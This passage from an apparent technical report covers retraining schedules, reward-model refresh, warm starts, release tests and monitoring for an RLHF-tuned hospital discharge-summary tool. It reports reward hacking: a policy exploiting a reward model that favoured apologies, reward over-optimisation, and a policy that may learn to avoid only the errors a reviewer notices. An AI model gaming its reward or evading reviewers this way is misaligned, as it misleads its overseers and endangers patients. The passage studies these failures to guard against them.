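A measured fall in quality is the best reason to retrain, but measuring it requires fresh expert labels on randomly chosen drafts. The ordinary corrections are not a random sample, because the specialists choose which drafts to open. Suppose the share of drafts that need correcting rises from 41% to 51%. Even if the team knew the starting figure exactly, it would need about 190 randomly chosen reviews for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The specialists take nearly four weeks to read that many drafts. Ye and Benton could collect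 100 expert grades at every check because their expert was a language model.

| Trigger | Runs in eight weeks | Cases checked before release | Longest wait for a used correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | 8 | 400 | Under a week |
| 30 new corrections | 2 | 100 | Five weeks |
| 30 new corrections, or four weeks since the last run | 3 | 150 | Three weeks |
| A measured fall in quality | Depends on quality | 50 per run, plus about 190 reviews to detect the fall | No limit |

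The combined trigger in the third row probably fits this hospital best. It would start runs in weeks 1, 5 and 7. The team shouldn't wait for a trigger to address a dangerous error, though. They can add a warning to the tool's prompt the same day and patch the reward model before the next run.

### How few updates can be enough

Some theory on bandit algorithms, like the one Misra and colleagues used to choose among policies, suggests that a system can learn nearly as well from a few updates as from constant ones. In the batched version, the algorithm receives its results and can change its plan only at the end of each batch. Regret here is the total shortfall over T picks rather than the average.

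An algorithm that updates after every pick can keep its worst-case regret to the order of √T. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) shows that about log₂(log T) batches are enough for the same rate. That number grows extraordinarily slowly. It is 2.6 for the hospital's 400 reviews and 3.8 for a million. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) proves that a number of this order is also necessary. With M batches of sizes fixed in advance and K options, worst-case regret is at least of order

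√K · T^(1 / (2 − 2^(1−M)))

The table leaves out K and the constants and sets T to 400.

| Batches | Power of T | Value for 400 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 400 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 54 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 31 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 24 |
| No limit | 1/2 | 20 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first one or two updates. Each batch should be longer than the last. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the 2015 schedule for three batches ends them after about 31, 170 and 400 total reviews.

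When one option is clearly the best, updating after every review can keep regret well below √T, and matching that takes more batches. In *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019), regret with B batches grows as T^(1/B) · log T. Once B reaches the natural logarithm of T, which is about 6 for 400 reviews, the factor T^(1/B) is about 2.7 for any T, so further batches can improve regret only by a constant factor.

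Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022), in *Batched Dueling Bandits*, extended the theory to noisy comparisons between two options, the closest case to preference pairs. On the order of log T batches were again enough to come close to the best sequential results. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) found a threshold of order log log T batches for algorithms that don't know in advance how clearly the best option stands out. Not knowing this hurts performance only slightly above the threshold, but the loss rises sharply below it.

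Irregular corrections break several of the theory's assumptions. The algorithm is supposed to set the length of each batch, but at the hospital that depends on when specialists have time. *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022) also requires the algorithm to commit to a fixed set of comparisons for each round and receive all the answers together. The hospital's specialists open a tenth of the drafts, and their answers come in bursts. The theory also assumes a fixed list of options, while every summary is new. It therefore supports retraining a handful of times rather than hundreds, but doesn't establish an exact number for the hospital.

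### Refreshing the reward model during policy training

A correction can become outdated within a single training run, because the policy soon writes outputs unlike any the experts have seen. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a run in which the reward model had accidentally learned to score responses highly if they contained apologies. The policy came to rely on apologies for reward, and training collapsed. An expert who read a few of those outputs would have noticed the apologies immediately.

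The best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues has a counterpart for reinforcement learning:

gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here d is again the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. The gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting value at d = e^(α/β), so the peak comes 37% of the way to the point where the whole gain is lost. Without a penalty, the KL divergence in their runs grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that would lose its whole gain after 1,000 steps would therefore peak after about 370.

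A KL penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't measurably improve the gold reward at a given distance from the original policy. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

More corrections of the old drafts wouldn't help much either. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain in average quality can't exceed

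σ √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among outputs, M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the chance that a given output would be a candidate answer to a new prompt. If p is 5% and K is not the limit, doubling M from 120 to 240 raises the ceiling only from 2.3σ to 2.5σ. However, the proof assumes that the team chose all the comparisons without knowing which outputs were good. A team that collects new corrections on an improved policy's outputs breaks that assumption, so this ceiling doesn't apply to it.

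Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models about once a week with fresh human comparisons in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) credits them with the first use of this approach and tests how well it works. In each of four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human annotators and compared two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the researchers then trained a new reward model and a new policy. The gap between the new reward model's scores and those of the 7-billion-parameter model narrowed with each round, but the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The policy had only 410 million parameters, and most of the trained reward models had 70 million.

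In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared several schedules on a 9-billion-parameter policy. One collected all its comparisons before training, another retrained from scratch on all the data so far after every 25,600 comparisons, and a third updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. More frequent updates helped, but retraining from scratch each time required too much computation, so they turned to small continuous updates.

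Those continuous updates had a serious problem, because the policy would improve for a while and then suddenly get much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with what they call an "affirmative nudge". For each response, the training signal is

p − ½ + ε

where p is the predicted probability that the response beats its rival and ε is a small positive number. The extra ε has the same effect as a weak imitation loss on the policy's own outputs. The best version also chose the most informative pairs to compare, and with fewer than 20,000 comparisons it matched the results of 200,000 collected in advance. The schedule therefore can't take all the credit for that tenfold saving. The paper's headline figure of a 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation to a million comparisons. A reward model simulated all the feedback, and each small update used more comparisons than the hospital's busiest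 week produced corrections.

Other researchers try to keep the reward model current without new labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives the reward model access to the policy's internal states, which change as the policy learns to exploit the reward model. *Cooper* (2025) trains the reward model and the policy together on mathematics problems. When its reward model scored answers only as right or wrong, the policy averaged 57.9% on two tests, against 57.5% with a fixed rule for checking answers and 54.9% for the baseline. The gain over the fixed rule was only 0.4 points, and discharge summaries have no answer key. Neither method can give the reward model information about a fault that no expert has corrected.

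### What to carry over from the last run

Starting from last month's weights to save time, known as a warm start, can make the model worse, as Ash and Adams (2019) found in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*. They trained an image classifier on half of a collection of small photographs and then on the whole collection. It classified 74.4% of unseen images correctly, while a classifier trained on the whole collection from the start reached 78.0%, even though both had learned the training images equally well. Even a few passes over the first half were enough to lower the final accuracy. In the second stage, the added images produced much larger gradients than the old ones.

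Logistic regression barely suffered. This is good news for the hospital if it trains only a head on a frozen network, which is a form of logistic regression. For larger networks, Ash and Adams suggest a compromise:

new starting weight = λ · old weight + a little random noise

with λ between 0 and 1. This let the classifier keep some of what it had learned, train faster than from scratch and generalise about as well. They add that their results don't contradict the benefits of pre-training when data are scarce. The hospital should therefore restart from the general reward model rather than from random weights, though nobody in that study fine-tuned a language model on a few dozen corrections.

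Resetting the policy also seems safer. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by returning to the original policy in every round. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement on average but didn't rescue the worst runs.

Wolf and colleagues also found that training the reward model on the comparisons from every round worked better than training on the newest round alone or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Part of the advantage must come from quantity, since by the fourth round the full set was four times as large. Replaying all the hospital's corrections would take almost no extra compute and is the simplest protection against forgetting. Training only on week 7's 31 corrections would discard 86 earlier ones.

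A correction should stay in the training data even after the tool has stopped making the mistake, unless the correction conflicts with current standards. If both models restart from their original versions, neither retains the fix, so the mistake can return if the correction has been deleted. The restarted policy will also begin by writing drafts much like the ones the oldest corrections describe.

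A milder option is to give old corrections less weight. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, weight each old comparison by how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce its two responses:

weight = [π_new(chosen) · π_new(rejected)] / [π_old(chosen) · π_old(rejected)]

In a correction, the policy writes only the draft, and the cardiologist edits it. If she would edit that draft the same way today, the probability of her edit cancels out and the weight becomes π_new(draft) / π_old(draft).

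These weights can differ greatly. If the new policy makes every token of a 300-token draft 1% less likely, the weight is 0.05. If it makes every token 1% more likely, the weight is 20, so one correction counts 400 times as much as another. Ackermann and colleagues bring the weights closer together by raising them to a small power, 0.001 in their language experiments. The two weights then become 0.997 and 1.003, so the two corrections count almost equally.

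Even so, their method raised the win rate of a small model's summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, measured by the reward model that had also supplied the labels. Most of the gain may have come from another change, which was to penalise drift from the latest policy after each round instead of drift from the original one. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. They also found that DPO did better than their method when labels were few, as they are at the hospital.

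The hospital should probably give all valid corrections the same weight, however old they are. Giving older corrections less weight would be simpler, but it would reduce the influence of the paediatrician's ten corrections before she had time to replace them. The hospital should probably also record which version of the tool wrote each draft, in case it needs the information later.

### Tests before release

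Every past correction can become a regression test, in which the team gives the new tool the same patient record and checks whether the old error has come back. A program can check a dose, but a specialist has to judge whether a paragraph is confusing. The tool may write a different summary each time, so the team should generate several for each record.

If a correction was also in the training data, passing the test may only show that the model has memorized that case. The team can set some corrections aside for testing, or change a detail, such as the child's weight, so that the right dose changes too. A single dangerous failure should block the release, whatever the average result. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because even if the new tool passes all 40 tests on unseen cases, its failure rate on such cases could still be as high as 7%.

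The corrections set aside for testing should differ from the training corrections as much as future ones will. A random split could put nearly identical corrections in both sets, because the cardiologist may have fixed the same phrase in 20 drafts in one afternoon. Splitting by time keeps those drafts together. The team can train on the 86 corrections from the first six weeks and test on the 34 from the last two.

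The check should also test the model on an expert whose corrections it hasn't seen. Leaving out the first cardiologist would remove her whole department, so a poor score would be hard to interpret. Leaving out the second cardiologist would be a better test, because the patients are similar and only the doctor is different.

These tests use old drafts or old faults, so the specialists also need to read what the new tool writes. They could compare the old and new tools' summaries for 50 patients, shown in random order and without labels, and pick the better one each time. If the tools were equally good, each would win about 25 times. At the usual 5% significance level, the new tool needs at least 33 wins to count as better.

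| How often the new tool's summary is really better | Chance that 50 cases show it | Cases needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 8% | 780 |
| 60% | 24% | 190 |
| 65% | 51% | 85 |
| 70% | 78% | 50 |
| 75% | 94% | 30 |

A comparison of 50 cases can therefore reliably detect only a large improvement, where the new summary is better about 70% of the time. Ties would make the test even weaker. If the specialists instead read 50 new summaries without comparing them to the old ones and counted those that needed correcting, the share would have to fall from 41% to about 22% for the test to be as likely to detect the improvement.

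Requiring 33 wins would block most useful updates. A team that can easily switch back to the old tool might release the new one if it wins at least 25 of the 50 comparisons and passes every safety test. A tool that is better in 60% of cases would have a 94% chance of passing the comparisons, while one that is worse in 60% of cases would have a 10% chance. The team should choose new patients for each release, because if it keeps reusing the same 50 cases, it will gradually tune its decisions to them.

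### Why a falling edit rate can mislead

After release, the edit rate is the easiest metric to monitor because the software already records it. But it depends on the experts as well as the drafts. A specialist who is tired, or who has come to trust the tool, will let more faults through. A policy trained on her corrections may also learn to avoid the errors she notices while still making those she misses.

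Suppose the specialists corrected 30% of the drafts they opened in the first month and 21% in the third. The team had also planted 20 known faults in practice copies each month, and the specialists caught 18 of them in the first month and 13 in the third. If they catch real faults at the same rates, 33% of the drafts were faulty in the first month (30% divided by 0.90) and 32% in the third (21% divided by 0.65), so the drop in corrections reflects little improvement in the drafts. With only 20 planted faults a month, the estimate is rough, and the true figure for the third month could be from about 25% to 51%.

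Review times are another clue. If the time per draft has halved and the drafts are no shorter, the specialists are probably skimming. The random audit sample helps too, if its reader is rested and has enough time.

A better safeguard is to keep using the old tool for a randomly chosen share of patients, without telling the specialists which tool wrote each draft. The same specialists then review drafts from both tools on the same days, so fatigue alone can't make the new tool look better. Fatigue can still hide a real difference, because a specialist who skims will miss faults in both tools' drafts. The comparison is also slow. If the specialists split their 400 reviews equally between the two tools, eight weeks would be enough to detect a fall in the correction rate from 41% to about 28%, but not a much smaller one.
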